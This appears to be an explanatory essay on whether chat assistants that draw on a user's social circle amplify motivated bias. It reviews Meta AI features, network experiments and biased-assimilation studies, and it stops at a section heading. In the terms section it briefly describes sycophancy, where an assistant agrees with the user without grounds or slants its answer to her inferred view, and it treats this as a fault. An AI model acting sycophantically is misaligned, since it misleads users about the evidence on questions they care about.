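# Do chat assistants that draw on a user's social circle amplify motivated bias, and does representative sampling of views reduce it?

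## The question, its terms and the argument behind it

Chat assistants answer questions in conversation. Some adjust their answers to the person asking, and some draw on opinions that the user's friends, groups and followed accounts post on social media. Suppose a town council proposes to replace the parking on a shopping street with a cycle lane. A resident who parks there every day asks her assistant whether the lane will hurt the shops. The assistant searches posts by her friends and neighbourhood groups, finds mostly complaints, and answers that local people expect trade to fall. She had hoped for that answer because it gives her a reason to oppose the plan.

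People tend to judge in favour of what they want to be true, and experiments show that groups whose members share such a bias can amplify it. It is less clear whether an assistant that picks or frames views according to the user's social circle has the same effect, and whether a more representative sample of views would reduce it. Nobody appears to have run an experiment on an assistant that draws on a user's friends, so the evidence is indirect. It comes from experiments on networks of people, audits of personalised assistants, and studies of how agreeable or slanted answers affect readers.

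### What assistants draw from social data

Meta owns both an assistant, Meta AI, and the networks where its users' friends post (Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp), so its products are a good place to look for real examples of the resident's situation.

Personalisation came first, with the launch of the Meta AI app in April 2025. Meta (2025) said that the assistant would draw on the user's profile and on content the user likes or engages with, and that it could combine Facebook and Instagram data for people who had linked the two accounts. Personalised responses were available immediately in the United States and Canada. These are data about the user, although a record of what she likes on Facebook is partly a record of what her friends post. *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (Naidu, 2025) reports that, under Facebook's privacy policy of December 2025,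 the platform also records what other people tell Meta's AI about a user.

Public posts are a second source. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, the language model that now powers Meta AI, and *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) advertised "context from your people". The features drew on a wider group than the friends this phrase suggests. A user who looks up a place can see public posts by locals, and a question about a trending topic brings up community posts. Only the shopping mode uses the creators and communities the user already follows, and it draws on them for ideas about what to buy. These features began rolling out in the United States that month, and Meta promised posts "woven directly into your answers" for later. A news report from the launch, *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark*, also said that links to posts worked but cited recommendations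 were still to come. It compared Meta AI's use of posts to that of Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's company xAI, which draws on posts on X.

Part of the promise had arrived by June in Facebook's AI Mode, a search tab that writes answers from public posts, including Group posts and short videos. Jungco (2026), in *Meta's New Facebook 'AI Mode' Pulls From Groups, Reels, and Posts*, quotes Meta's description of answers rooted in "the culture, opinions, and recommendations people share publicly". The feature was then rolling out in the United States, according to The Next Web's *Facebook now has an AI search engine*, and a separate Meta app called Forum already had an "Ask" tab for querying Group discussions. Neither article mentions any preference for posts by the asker's own friends or groups. In July Meta began rolling out, in select markets, a research function that combines the web with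 what "creators and communities share on our apps". Meta also trains its models on publicly shared posts, but that training is the same for every user, so it does not tie an answer to one person's circle.

Private conversations are a third source, and assistants have narrower access to them. In May 2026 Meta was testing side chats, in which a member of a group chat asks the assistant privately and gets an answer "grounded in what your group is discussing". WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp is testing a private Side Chat feature with Meta AI* described the WhatsApp version as open to a very small number of users. There, the assistant can read only the conversation in which the user opens it, but web search is on by default, so an answer can also include material from outside the group. A viral post had claimed that Meta's AI could read private WhatsApp chats unless users changed a setting, which the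 digital-rights group EFF called false. Muse, a personal agent that Meta launched in September, stores details such as friends' dietary restrictions and works with the apps its user chooses to connect (Meta, 2026). Since late November it has also been available in Instagram's direct messages, where it can summarise the user's latest conversations, according to TechRadar's *Meta's Muse just slipped into some Instagram users DMs*.

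The resident's case therefore combines separate features. An assistant can already answer her from public posts, some of which her neighbours may have written, and summarise some of her private threads. Meta does not describe a feature in any of these announcements that answers a disputed question specifically from her friends' posts. A side chat opened inside a neighbourhood group comes closest, because the assistant uses the group's own messages as context for its answer.

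### Terms

*Motivated bias* is a tendency to favour conclusions one wants to be true, whether or not they are correct. The resident wants to keep her parking space, so she leans toward thinking that the lane will hurt the shops. *Biased assimilation* is a tendency to give more weight to evidence that fits one's present view than to evidence against it. For example, a traffic engineer with no stake in the street may have predicted a fall in trade last year and now find fault only with the surveys that report a rise.

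*Amplification* is a rise in bias-aligned judgements above the rate among similar people judging alone. If 60 of 100 drivers judging alone expect trade to fall, and 75 of 100 similar drivers expect it after hearing from one another, the extra 15 are amplification. *Polarisation* occurs when opinions across a whole population move further apart or toward the extremes. If drivers grow surer that trade will fall while cyclists grow surer that it will rise, the population has polarised. In a town of only drivers, amplification could be strong without residents' opinions moving further apart.

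A user's *social circle* consists of the friends, groups and followed accounts whose views reach her. *Homophily* is the tendency of connected people to resemble one another, including in opinion. Most of the resident's friends drive, because she met them at an office park that no bus serves.

*Sycophancy* is a fault in the assistant. If the resident writes that the lane will ruin the street and the assistant agrees without grounds, that is agreement sycophancy. If the assistant has only inferred that she drives and describes the plan as a driver would see it, that is perspective sycophancy. In both cases the slant comes from the user. An assistant that is not sycophantic could still pass on her friends' slant by summarising their posts faithfully.

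A *personalised assistant* is a chat assistant whose answers depend on stored or inferred facts about the user. Its answers can lean by *selection* (which views they include) or by *framing* (the order, emphasis and wording they give those views). An answer that quotes four shopkeepers against the lane and none in favour leans by selection. An answer that quotes two on each side but introduces one pair as "locals" and the other as "campaigners" leans by framing.

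One remedy is *representative perspective sampling*, which means choosing the views to present so that they match a stated wider population (the *target population*) and not only the user's circle. For the cycle lane, that population might be all adults in the town. Another is *resampling*, which uses only views from the circle but gives more weight to those that are under-represented. If eight friends oppose the lane and two support it, drawing each supporter's post four times as often as each opponent's gives an even mix. If all ten oppose it, resampling can't add a supporting view.

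### Log-odds

Researchers often measure bias in log-odds instead of percentages because evidence adds on the log-odds scale. The log-odds of an answer are the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of the alternative, or ln(p / (1 − p)). A probability of 50% gives 0, 60% gives 0.41, 75% gives 1.10 and 90% gives 2.20. If a survey result is three times as likely when the lane hurts trade as when it does not, it adds ln 3, or 1.10, to any reader's log-odds that the lane hurts trade. It takes an undecided reader from 50% to 75%, and a second independent result of the same strength takes her from 75% to 90%. A bias can also be added as a fixed amount. A bias of 0.41 moves someone from 50% to 60%, but it moves someone whose evidence supports 75% only to about 82%, so the same bias looks smaller in percentage points in the second case. Pieces of evidence can be added this way only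 if they are independent, so five friends who repeat one shopkeeper's letter should count as one piece of evidence.

### Two hard cases for the definition of amplification

Suppose first that the resident's circle tends to oppose the lane and is right that it would cut trade. Drivers who read the circle's posts will expect a fall in trade more often than drivers who judge alone. By the definition above their bias has grown, but it seems odd to fault them for moving toward the truth. When the wanted answer to a single question is also the true one, learning and bias both make people more likely to give it, so nobody can tell them apart. Their effects differ over a set of questions in which the wanted answer is true half the time. Learning raises the share of wanted answers where those answers are true and lowers it where they are false, while bias raises it in both cases. Comparing people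 with opposite wishes can also help. If the same posts move drivers and cyclists equally toward expecting a fall, the drivers' wishes do not explain the movement.

The other hard case is a user who becomes both more accurate and more biased. Invented figures for one user over many questions show that this is possible. The answer the user wants is true for half of the questions.

| | Alone | With the assistant |
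|---|---|---|
| Gives the wanted answer when it is true | 60% | 90% |
| Gives the wanted answer when it is false | 50% | 55% |
| Correct overall | 55% | 67.5% |
| Gives the wanted answer overall | 55% | 72.5% |
| Bias (average of the log-odds in the first two rows) | 0.20 | 1.20 |

Her overall accuracy has risen by 12.5 points, so someone who cared only about accuracy would recommend the assistant. But she has improved only on questions where the truth suited her, and she is now wrong slightly more often on the others. This rightly counts as amplification. A study therefore has to report accuracy and bias separately, since neither can be inferred from the other. Experimenters who ask people to judge the colours of dots on a screen can measure both because they set the true answer, but the truth about a cycle lane may take years to emerge.

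### The argument in five premises

The worry about the resident and her assistant can be stated as five claims, the last of which should follow from the first four if the argument is sound.

1. The user has a motivated bias on the question.
2. The user's social circle shares that bias.
3. The assistant's answer carries the circle's lean, through selection or framing.
4. The user takes the answer at face value, without allowing for where its views came from.
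5. The user ends up with more bias than she would show alone.

Suppose the evidence about the lane is evenly balanced, and the resident and her ten friends each have a bias of 0.41 in log-odds, so each alone has a 60% chance of expecting trade to fall. Six friends post that it will fall and four that it will not, and the assistant reports the split exactly. The resident treats each post as an independent sign of the truth that is right 60% of the time, so each post moves her by 0.41 in one direction or the other. The surplus of two posts adds 0.81, and with her own 0.41 she reaches 1.22, or 77%. Yet the friends have told her nothing about the shops, because their shared wish would produce a six-to-four split without any evidence. If she had known this and allowed for it, she would have stayed at 60%.

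Premise 2 matters as much as premise 4. If her friends had no stake in the parking and each really was right 60% of the time, a six-to-four split among them would have been weak but genuine evidence, and she would have been right to adjust her view. Premise 2 therefore requires that her friends share her wish, which can't be established just by showing that they share her opinion. Some of them may oppose this cycle lane because they keep shops on another street that tried one and their takings fell.

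Premise 3 concerns how assistants behave, so audits of personalised answers bear on it. The circle's posts may have caused a slanted answer, or the assistant may have inferred the user's opinion and agreed with it. To tell which, an auditor would have to change the posts and leave the user's profile unchanged. Premise 4 depends partly on the assistant's design. Jungco points out that users who cannot easily see where an AI Mode answer came from will find it harder to judge its reliability. The resident could hardly discount her neighbourhood group's complaints if she did not know she was reading them.

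Premise 5 depends heavily on what "alone" excludes. The definition of amplification compares the user with similar people who have neither the assistant nor the circle. But a resident who never opens the assistant still sees her friends' posts in her feed, and one who uses an assistant with no social data still gets an answer. Researchers would also need to compare the user with both of these residents before attributing bias to the assistant's use of the circle. The assistant might leave a user more biased than thinking alone would, but less biased than an hour of scrolling through her friends' posts.

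## How a group enlarges a bias its members share

The argument about the resident depends on the claim that people who share a wish become more biased when they hear from one another. Hardy, Thompson and colleagues (2023) tested this claim in *Resampling reduces bias amplification in experimental social networks*, using a task so simple that the researchers could set the true answer, the answer participants wished for, and the group.

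### The dot experiment

The team recruited 2,400 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Each player saw eight screens of 100 blue and green dots, each for one second, and said which colour had more dots. Players learned the results only at the end. The task was hard because the split was always 52 to 48 or 51 to 49, and the dots varied at random in size and position. People working alone got about 60% of answers right.

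A correct answer earned 50 points, worth five cents. To make half of the players want to see one colour, the team paid them an extra point for every dot of that colour, which was chosen at random for each player. Someone paid for green earned 52 points from a screen with 52 green dots, whatever she answered. The bonus therefore gave her a reason to hope for green without rewarding her for answering green. The other half received a flat 400 points instead, which matched the average dot bonus.

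The experiment also varied whether players worked alone or saw how eight earlier players had judged a screen with the same dot counts. Those who saw the earlier judgments got a tally such as "six of eight workers chose emerald" (the cover story was about mining gemstones), both before the dots appeared and as they answered. Crossing the two factors gave four conditions, each with ten separate networks. A network ran in eight waves of eight people, and each wave saw the answers of the wave before. The first wave always worked alone, and its answers started the chain for the matching network.

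The way the team reported earlier answers to players matters a great deal for the cycle-lane case. Each wave contained four players paid for blue and four paid for green, so a plain tally would have mixed opposite wishes. To prevent this, the team counted how many of the eight had chosen their own colour and reported that number in terms of the next player's colour. If five had, a player paid for green read that five had chosen green, while a player paid for blue read the same number for blue. The dots on the screen swapped colours in the same way. Every player therefore saw a group that appeared to share her wish.

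The design guarantees that the group shares the bias (premise 2) and that the report carries it (premise 3), then tests whether the bias grows. It doesn't show how often real social circles are like-minded. In a later experiment, the same team dropped the recoding and grouped people who were paid for the same colour.

Players without a dot bonus also had an assigned colour, which nobody told them about, so the same measures exist for all four conditions.

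| | No colour bonus, alone | No colour bonus, in a network | Colour bonus, alone | Colour bonus, in a network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the assigned colour | 52.6% | 51.2% | 56.2% | 61.8% |
| Correct overall | 60.4% | 65.4% | 60.8% | 64.6% |
| Correct when the assigned colour had more dots | 63.0% | 66.7% | 67.0% | 76.4% |
| Correct when it had fewer | 57.9% | 64.2% | 54.6% | 52.8% |

Among players with a colour bonus, those in a network chose the favoured colour 61.8% of the time, compared with 56.2% for those working alone. This is amplification as defined earlier, because players were randomly assigned to work alone or in a network. The odds of choosing the favoured colour were about 26% higher in the network (95% confidence interval roughly 16% to 38%). Accuracy was also higher in the network, at 64.6% compared with 60.8%.

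Players with no colour bonus also chose their assigned colour slightly more than half the time when working alone. They had no reason to favour it, so a chance feature of the displays, such as larger dots in that colour, may explain the excess. The gap between players with and without the bonus is therefore a fairer measure of motivated bias. This gap was 3.6 points among people working alone and 10.6 points in networks.

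The last two rows of the table come from an exploratory analysis in *Bias amplification in experimental social networks is reduced by resampling* (Hardy, Thompson and colleagues, 2022), a preprint of the same study. Players with a colour bonus improved by more than nine percentage points on screens where the correct answer matched their bonus colour. They did not improve on the other screens, where their accuracy fell from 54.6% to 52.8%, a change within the range of chance. Players with no bonus improved on both kinds of screen. Like the invented user in the previous section, the players with a bonus became both more accurate and more biased. On the log-odds measure used for her, their bias doubled from 0.26 to 0.53.

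The preprint's supplement tests whether the coloured icons that displayed the tally primed players to see more of that colour. It uses the 792 occasions when the earlier players had split four to four. On these, the software picked one colour at random and showed it as the choice of four out of eight. The colour it picked had no detectable effect on the answers. Players seem to have responded to the number of people who agreed, as a theory of social evidence requires.

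### The model, step by step

Hardy and colleagues explain the result with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence. In log-odds the rule is a sum. For a player deciding whether her favoured colour has more dots, it reads:

log-odds of the favoured colour = α(k − n/2) + γ + β

The term γ (gamma) is the evidence from the dots, positive when they point to the favoured colour and negative when they point away. The term β (beta) is the player's bias, which acts like a prior belief in the favoured colour. The remaining term is the evidence she takes from the n earlier players, k of whom chose her colour.

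That social term follows from assuming she believes that each earlier player was right with probability 1 − ε, independently of the rest. If her colour has more dots, the chance of seeing k answers for it and n − k against is proportional to (1 − ε)ᵏ εⁿ⁻ᵏ. If the other colour has more, the exponents swap. Dividing the first chance by the second gives ((1 − ε)/ε)²ᵏ⁻ⁿ, whose logarithm is (2k − n) ln((1 − ε)/ε). Writing α (alpha) for 2 ln((1 − ε)/ε) turns this into α(k − n/2). An even split therefore adds nothing, and each answer beyond it adds α.

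To get back to a probability, one computes 1/(1 + e⁻ᴸ), where L is the total log-odds.

Accuracy and bias rise together because γ and β enter the sum in the same way. Both push a wave's answers in some direction, and the combined push reaches the next wave through the tally, where that wave adds its own. The two pushes reinforce each other when the dots favour the wanted colour but partly cancel when the dots favour the other colour, so the tally then transmits little of either.

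Passing on γ is useful. In *Overcoming Individual Limitations Through Distributed Computation* (Hardy, Krafft and colleagues, 2022), players classified imaginary gemstones using four new laboratory results and the verdicts of the previous "shift" of players. The paper proves that if individuals have no bias and learn from a randomly chosen predecessor in a simple way, a very large population ends up believing what a perfect reasoner would conclude from all the evidence anyone had seen. A substantial part of the players' behaviour fitted that account. But learning from other people's verdicts transmits β just as efficiently as γ, and β contains no information about the dots.

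The amplification depends on the assumption that players take earlier answers at face value, as the resident did with her friends' posts. A player who allowed for her predecessors' shared wish would compare the tally with the score she would expect from that wish alone, rather than with four out of eight. In the formula, she would replace n/2 with a higher baseline.

### Following the bias through the waves

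Fitting the model to the data gave α = 0.232 in the networks and an average β of about 0.27 among players working alone. With those values and a screen that gives no evidence either way (γ = 0), a person alone has log-odds of 0.27 of choosing the favoured colour, which is a 56.7% chance. Eight such people (n = 8) produce 4.54 favourable answers on average, 0.54 more than an even split. This excess adds 0.232 × 0.54, or about 0.125, to the next wave's log-odds. Feeding each wave's average into the next gives the following results.

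| Wave | Favourable answers seen, out of 8 | Log-odds | Share choosing the favoured colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none shown | 0.270 | 56.7% |
| 2 | 4.54 | 0.395 | 59.7% |
| 3 | 4.78 | 0.451 | 61.1% |
| 4 | 4.89 | 0.476 | 61.7% |
| 8 | 4.97 | 0.494 | 62.1% |

The share settles just above 62%. More than half of the rise happens when people first see others' answers, and each later wave adds less. If the baseline were 4.54 instead of 4, the social term would be zero in wave 2 and the share would stay at 56.7%.

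This approximation uses averages. Real tallies are whole numbers that vary, so one group of eight may see three favourable answers while another sees seven. Hardy and colleagues instead track the probability of every possible tally from one wave to the next, which gives a slightly lower average at these values.

The approximation is close to the overall result, averaging 61.5% over waves 2 to 8, compared with 61.8% in the experiment. It is less accurate when the screens are split by whether the truth suits the players. If the dots contribute 0.45 for or against the favoured colour, roughly what the solitary players' answers imply, the same calculation predicts that networked players will answer correctly about 77% of the time when the truth suits them and 58% when it does not. The actual figures were 76.4% and 52.8%, so the model wrongly predicts some improvement when the truth does not suit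 them.

In the fitted model, networked players had an average bias of 0.371 even after allowing for the tallies they had seen, compared with 0.268 for people working alone, although the uncertainty ranges overlap slightly. Players may have given more weight to tallies they liked than to those they didn't, a possibility the model does not allow for. Simply passing on answers explains much of the amplification, but perhaps not all of it.

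### When amplification stays bounded

A short formula gives the size of the effect. Near an even split, log-odds of L correspond to a probability of about 0.5 + L/4. The average surplus in a group of n is then nL/4, and it adds (nα/4)L to the next wave's log-odds. If r stands for nα/4, the bias grows from β to β(1 + r), then to β(1 + r + r²), and so on. As long as r is below 1, the sum approaches a limit:

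final log-odds ≈ β / (1 − nα/4)

In the dot experiment, r is 8 × 0.232/4 = 0.464, so the gain is about 1.87. A bias of 0.27 becomes roughly 0.50, which corresponds to a probability of 62.3%. The final value in the table is slightly lower because the probability curve flattens as it moves away from 50%.

If r is above 1, each wave is larger than the one before and the formula no longer applies, though the flattening of the curve still keeps the share below 100%. For example, eight people with α = 0.6 have r = 1.2. With no bias, an even split is unstable, and the averaged calculation settles at either 83% or 17% for a given colour, depending on which colour takes an early lead. A small bias of 0.1 moves those resting points to 86% and 25%, so the group could hold a firm majority for the colour its members don't want if it happened to start with one. A larger bias, such as 0.27, removes the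 lower resting point and leaves only one, at about 90%. In a real group of eight, chance would occasionally tip the majority from one colour to the other.

Economists know this threshold from models of choices such as whether to finish school. Brock and Durlauf (2001), in *Discrete Choice with Social Interactions I*, showed that a population choosing between two options can have several stable outcomes once social influence passes a certain strength. Beyond that point, a lopsided majority is poor evidence of a strong shared wish, because social influence can produce such a majority even when the shared wish is very weak.

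The dot players stayed well below the threshold because they gave little weight to one another's answers. Their α of 0.232 means that they treated each earlier answer as right only 53% of the time, although people working alone were right about 61% of the time. If they had assumed that accuracy, α would have been 0.88 and r about 1.76. The resident in the earlier example treated each of ten posts as right 60% of the time, which makes α about 0.81 and r about 2. If her friends read one another's posts in the same way, her circle would be past the threshold.

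The value of r also depends on how many earlier answers people see. At the dot players' α, it would pass 1 with 18 answers on display. But people may well give each answer less weight when they see more of them, so 18 can't be taken as a safe limit for a feed or a summary.

### Do people take others' judgements at face value?

The small α is weak evidence that players were already correcting for their predecessors' bias. A low weight reduces the influence of everything in the tally, including the useful information, whereas a correction for a shared wish would move the baseline. α would also be low if players trusted their own eyes or paid little attention to the icons. Hardy and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption may fail where a group's identity, goals and biases are more explicit than in the laboratory.

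They support that caution by citing Whalen, Griffiths and Buchsbaum (2018), *Sensitivity to Shared Information in Social Learning*, which tested whether people notice when several informants rely on the same evidence. In the first experiment, 123 people judged whether a bag held mostly red or mostly blue balls. Three informants said red, and the participant then drew a blue ball. If each informant had seen a separate ball, their reports should easily have outweighed the blue one (by odds of 25 to 1, if the informants simply named the likelier colour). If all three had seen the same ball, the evidence was evenly balanced. Participants did adjust for the shared ball. They were less sensitive to whether informants had heard one another's answers, and an effect of this became clear only in a third experiment designed to make the difference larger.

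Other experiments found less correction. In *Naïve information aggregation in human social learning* (Fränken, Valentin and colleagues, 2024), participants used the colour of the fish they caught to guess which of two planets they had landed on. They could also see two other players' running guesses. In some conditions, the experimenters told them that one of those players could see the other's guesses, which made agreement between the two weaker evidence. Across three experiments, a model that ignores this dependence described most participants best.

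The friendship paradox is the fact that a person's friends have, on average, more connections than people in general, because well-connected people appear in many friendship lists. Charness, Feri and colleagues (2026), in *The friendship paradox*, placed 320 people in networks of 20 and paid them for choosing a number that depended partly on the average choice of everyone else. Well-connected players had a reason to choose high numbers, so the choices of a player's neighbours tended to be higher than those of the whole network. Everyone could see the map of connections and could, in principle, have allowed for this, but those who saw only their neighbours' choices responded as if the neighbours were typical. The error cost them money, and they kept making it over 30 rounds and after moving to a different position in the network.

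These results probably differ because the correction was easier in some cases than in others. When three people look at one ball, it is obvious that their three reports should count as one. Working out from a map how unusual one's neighbours are takes effort, and tracking who influenced whom over ten rounds of fishing is not much easier. A driver reading other drivers' complaints may be closer to these hard cases, since the driver can't tell from a post how much of the opinion comes from evidence and how much from a wish to park.

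All three studies, however, concern shared information or an unrepresentative sample, and none gave the other people a shared wish. Hardy and colleagues did give players a shared wish but did not vary what players knew about it. Telling some players that their predecessors had earned money for green dots would directly test premise 4 with only a small change to the original design.

### Limits of the dot task

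The features that make the experiment strong also make it unlike the cycle lane case. A player could gain at most four points, less than half a cent, from a screen with 52 dots of her colour rather than 48. It is remarkable that such a small incentive produced any bias, but the resident's parking space is worth far more to her. With the same α, a person who chose the favoured answer 70% of the time when alone, because she wanted it to be true, would choose it about 80% of the time in a like-minded group. But there is no good reason to assume that α would be the same. The resident might trust her neighbours more than a player trusts eight anonymous workers, or she might know which of them drive and discount what they write.

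Players also had no part of their identity at stake. Their friends would not think less of them for seeing more blue dots, and they had not defended a position in public before seeing the tally. Hardy and colleagues caution that changing the social information people see may influence beliefs less on complex topics tied to identity and experience. Identity could also make people hold on to a group's answer for reasons unrelated to evidence, which a model built on Bayes' rule does not represent.

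The tallies also gave players unusually little information. Each was only a count of eight answers, whereas friends who oppose a cycle lane give reasons, some of which may be new to the reader and true. An argument, a shopkeeper's accounts or a visibly poor source could make a reader more or less willing to follow the majority, and the tallies included none of these. The players saw the tallies for about four minutes, on a question they had no reason to think about again.

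## Biased assimilation, and when groups reduce bias instead

In the model of the dot experiment, players give every earlier answer the same weight, and their wish is a separate term. In biased assimilation, people instead weigh the evidence itself unevenly. If a driver and a cyclist read the same two surveys and each finds fault only with the one that contradicts their view, both could become more certain of their views.

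### Does mixed evidence drive people apart?

Lord, Ross and Lepper ran the classic test of biased assimilation in 1979. They surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and chose 48 with firm views on the death penalty, half in favour and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not. One study compared neighbouring states with and without the death penalty, while the other compared murder rates before and after states adopted it. The researchers varied which method went with which finding. For each study, students saw the result first, then the methods, critics' objections and the replies.

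Guess and Coppock later repeated the experiment in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash* (2018), and their online appendix (2020) reprints the original results. In the original, supporters of the death penalty rated the study that found deterrence 3.1 points better conducted than the other study, on a scale from −8 to 8. Opponents rated it 1.8 points worse. By the end, supporters said they had moved 1.5 points further in favour, and opponents 1.7 points further against. Most of this divergence appeared only after the students had read the methods and criticisms. When they knew only the results, both groups moved in the direction of each finding.

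The uneven ratings have held up well, but the divergence has not. Lord and colleagues asked students how much their views had changed, which people may misjudge. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found polarisation on capital punishment in such self-reports, but not when they compared attitudes measured before and after. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, distinguished between people who moved from a moderate view to an extreme one and people who started neutral and took a side. They concluded that the first kind of change does happen after mixed evidence, but infrequently.

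The original experiment also had no comparison group, since every student read one study on each side. Guess and Coppock added one by randomly giving people different pairs of reports: two for deterrence, two against, one of each, or pairs that included inconclusive findings. *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)* gives the number of participants as 686. Among the 118 who read one report on each side, supporters and opponents again reported diverging, by even more than in 1979. The comparisons between randomly assigned groups did not show this divergence. Reading two reports for deterrence rather than two against raised belief in deterrence by about one point on a seven-point scale, among both supporters and opponents. People who read one report on each side believed in deterrence slightly more than people who read two inconclusive reports, by 0.28 points among supporters, which is within the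 range of chance, and 0.30 among opponents. So if mixed evidence had any effect, it moved both groups in the same direction.

Across this experiment and two others, on gun control and the minimum wage, 23 of 24 estimated effects were in the direction of the information. Because these are averages, Guess and Coppock acknowledge that a few people may have moved the other way. In the death-penalty experiment, each side's belief in deterrence moved more after unwelcome reports than after welcome ones. This is the opposite of biased assimilation, although it may partly reflect that people near one end of a scale have more room to move toward the middle.

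Rating evidence as poor is therefore different from ignoring it. The resident might call a favourable traffic survey sloppy and still become less sure that the cycle lane will hurt the shops.

### A model of unequal weighting

Dandekar, Goel and Lee (2012), in *Biased Assimilation, Homophily and the Dynamics of Polarization*, built the 1979 finding into a model of people who influence one another. Each person's opinion x is a number between 0 and 1. For the cycle lane, 1 can stand for full support for the claim that trade will fall and 0 for full support for the claim that it won't. At each step, a person updates by this rule:

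new x = (wx + xᵇs) / (w + xᵇs + (1 − x)ᵇ(d − s))

She gives her own opinion a weight of w and her friends' opinions a total weight of d. Her friends' support for "trade will fall" is s, the sum of their opinions, each multiplied by its weight, and their support for the opposite is d − s. She multiplies her friends' support for each side by her own support for that side raised to the power b, the bias parameter. When b is 0, both multipliers equal 1 and she simply averages the opinions, as in an older model by the statistician Morris DeGroot.

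For example, a driver whose opinion is 0.7 gives weight 1 to herself and to each of two friends, whose opinions are 0.9 and 0.1. Her friends are evenly split, so s and d − s both equal 1. If b is 2, she multiplies their support for a fall by 0.7², or 0.49, and their support for the opposite by 0.3², or 0.09. Her new opinion is (0.7 + 0.49) / (1 + 0.49 + 0.09), or 0.75. The table also includes a cyclist who starts at 0.3 and hears from the same two friends.

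| Bias parameter b | Driver, starting at 0.70 | Cyclist, starting at 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

After hearing the same thing, the two move closer if b is 0, stay where they are if b is 1, and move apart if b is 2.

Unequal weighting can also exaggerate an imbalance in the opinions someone reads. Suppose she keeps reading a fixed mix that is 60% in favour of "trade will fall". With b at 0 her opinion ends at 0.60, and with b at 0.5 it ends at 0.69. With b at 2 it moves to 1 if it starts above 0.4, and to 0 if it starts below.

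#### Why homophily alone does not polarise

Dandekar and colleagues measure disagreement by squaring the difference in opinion between each pair of connected people, weighting it by the strength of their tie, and summing the results. They call a process polarising if it raises this total. They prove that plain averaging can never do so, however strong people's preference for friends like themselves (homophily). An average always lies within the range of the opinions that go into it, so nobody can become more extreme than the most extreme person she listens to. Homophily can still slow the approach to agreement.

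The proof depends partly on measuring disagreement only between people who are connected. Two tight camps with few ties between them score low on this measure, although most observers would call them polarised. If the measure covers every pair of people, averaging can increase disagreement under some patterns of ties. The paper shows that a variant in which all members of a group move toward the group's average cannot increase disagreement even on that broader measure.

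Their main result adds bias to homophily. It concerns two camps of equal size, one starting at some opinion above 0.5 and the other equally far below it. Everyone has the same b and gives no weight to her own previous opinion except through that bias. If h is the number of friends a person has in her own camp for each friend in the other, the outcomes are:

| Condition | Outcome |
|---|---|
| b < 2/(h + 1) | Consensus: everyone ends at 0.5 |
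| 2/(h + 1) ≤ b < 1 | Lasting disagreement: the camps settle at two opinions equally far from 0.5 |
| b ≥ 1 | Polarisation: one camp ends at 1 and the other at 0 |

If people have four friends in their own camp for each one in the other, the lower threshold for b is 0.4. With b at 0.5, the camps settle at about 0.87 and 0.13. Camps that start at 0.6 and 0.4 therefore move apart, while camps that start at 0.95 and 0.05 move closer. Once b reaches 1, even slight homophily polarises the camps completely.

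The paper does not estimate b for real people, and it calls for experiments on how strong biased assimilation is. Guess and Coppock's results give no sign that b reaches 1 after a single reading of mixed evidence, since their two camps did not move apart. The model is better evidence of what unequal weighting could do over many rounds than of what it usually does. Unequal weighting is also only one route to polarisation. *Opinion dynamics* (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) reviews others, including models in which people move away from those they disagree with. *Geometric opinion exchange polarizes in every dimension* (Alidou, Baligács and Hazła, 2025) uses the name "biased assimilation" for a rule of this repelling kind and proves that it almost always ends in two opposite camps or a single united one. Repulsion is a stronger assumption than unequal weighting, and the average effects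 in Guess and Coppock's experiments are evidence against it.

Dandekar and colleagues also apply their model to recommendations for readers who own red and blue books. One algorithm recommends the book most strongly linked to a reader through other people's collections. For someone whose books are 70% red, it recommends red more than 70% of the time, so it polarises even readers who accept both colours equally. Two other algorithms, one that starts from a randomly chosen book the reader owns and one that follows a random path through other readers' collections, polarise only readers who favour their own colour. An assistant that always quoted the closest match to a user's history could therefore exaggerate the user's lean, whereas random selection from the same material would not.

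### When the wish and the present view conflict

Biased assimilation and the passing-on of a shared wish can look alike, because most people already believe what they would like to be true. They can be told apart when someone doubts what she wants to be true. Suppose a driver wants the lane to hurt trade but has read enough to doubt that it will. If her friends pass on a shared wish and she takes their posts at face value, she moves toward expecting a fall in trade. If she favours whatever fits her present view, she discounts their complaints and keeps her doubts. Across a population, a shared wish moves everyone's beliefs in one direction, whereas biased assimilation strengthens whichever view each person holds and can split a group even when its members have no preference about the answer.

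In *Social Exchange of Motivated Beliefs*, Oprea and Yuksel (2021) studied people with this conflict. Their 220 participants at the University of California, Santa Barbara, worked in sessions of 20. In the main version, each took a short intelligence test and then used a slider to report the probability of having scored in the top half. They could adjust the slider for three minutes, and reporting truthfully at every moment gave them the best chance of winning ten dollars. After 45 seconds, 100 participants began to see the slider of a partner from the same half, so either both had scored in the top half or neither had. Another 60 took the test but never saw a partner's slider, and the last 60 exchanged beliefs about which group the software had randomly assigned them to.

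Before the exchange, people in the bottom half gave themselves a 59% chance of being in the top half. During the exchange, the partner with the lower estimate moved, on average, 53% of the way toward the higher one, while the partner with the higher estimate moved only 9% of the way down, which could be due to chance. The less confident partners in the bottom half raised their estimates by 17 percentage points, away from the truth. Beliefs did not drift this way when people saw no partner or when the groups were random.

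Participants gave a partner's belief about 36% of its face value in log-odds when the partner thought a top-half score more likely than not, and about 3% when the partner thought it less likely. Biased assimilation does not explain this difference, because the pessimists should then have trusted other pessimists. A uniform habit of taking others at face value does not explain it either, because participants gave good news much more weight than bad. Oprea and Yuksel suggest that people judge others to be better informed when they would like them to be right. If they do, premise 4 is too simple, and a like-minded circle could amplify bias more than it would if people only passed on answers. The same tendency might explain the additional bias that the dot players showed in networks.

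Halfway through, the experimenters gave both partners a test result that was right 75% of the time. Participants responded about equally to good and bad results, and most of the additional bias disappeared. The pessimists who had seen a partner still ended up about ten points higher than comparable people who had not. People seem to have had less room to give welcome information extra weight when they knew how reliable it was, and a friend's post about the cycle lane doesn't come with a reliability figure.

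### Partisan groups that became more accurate

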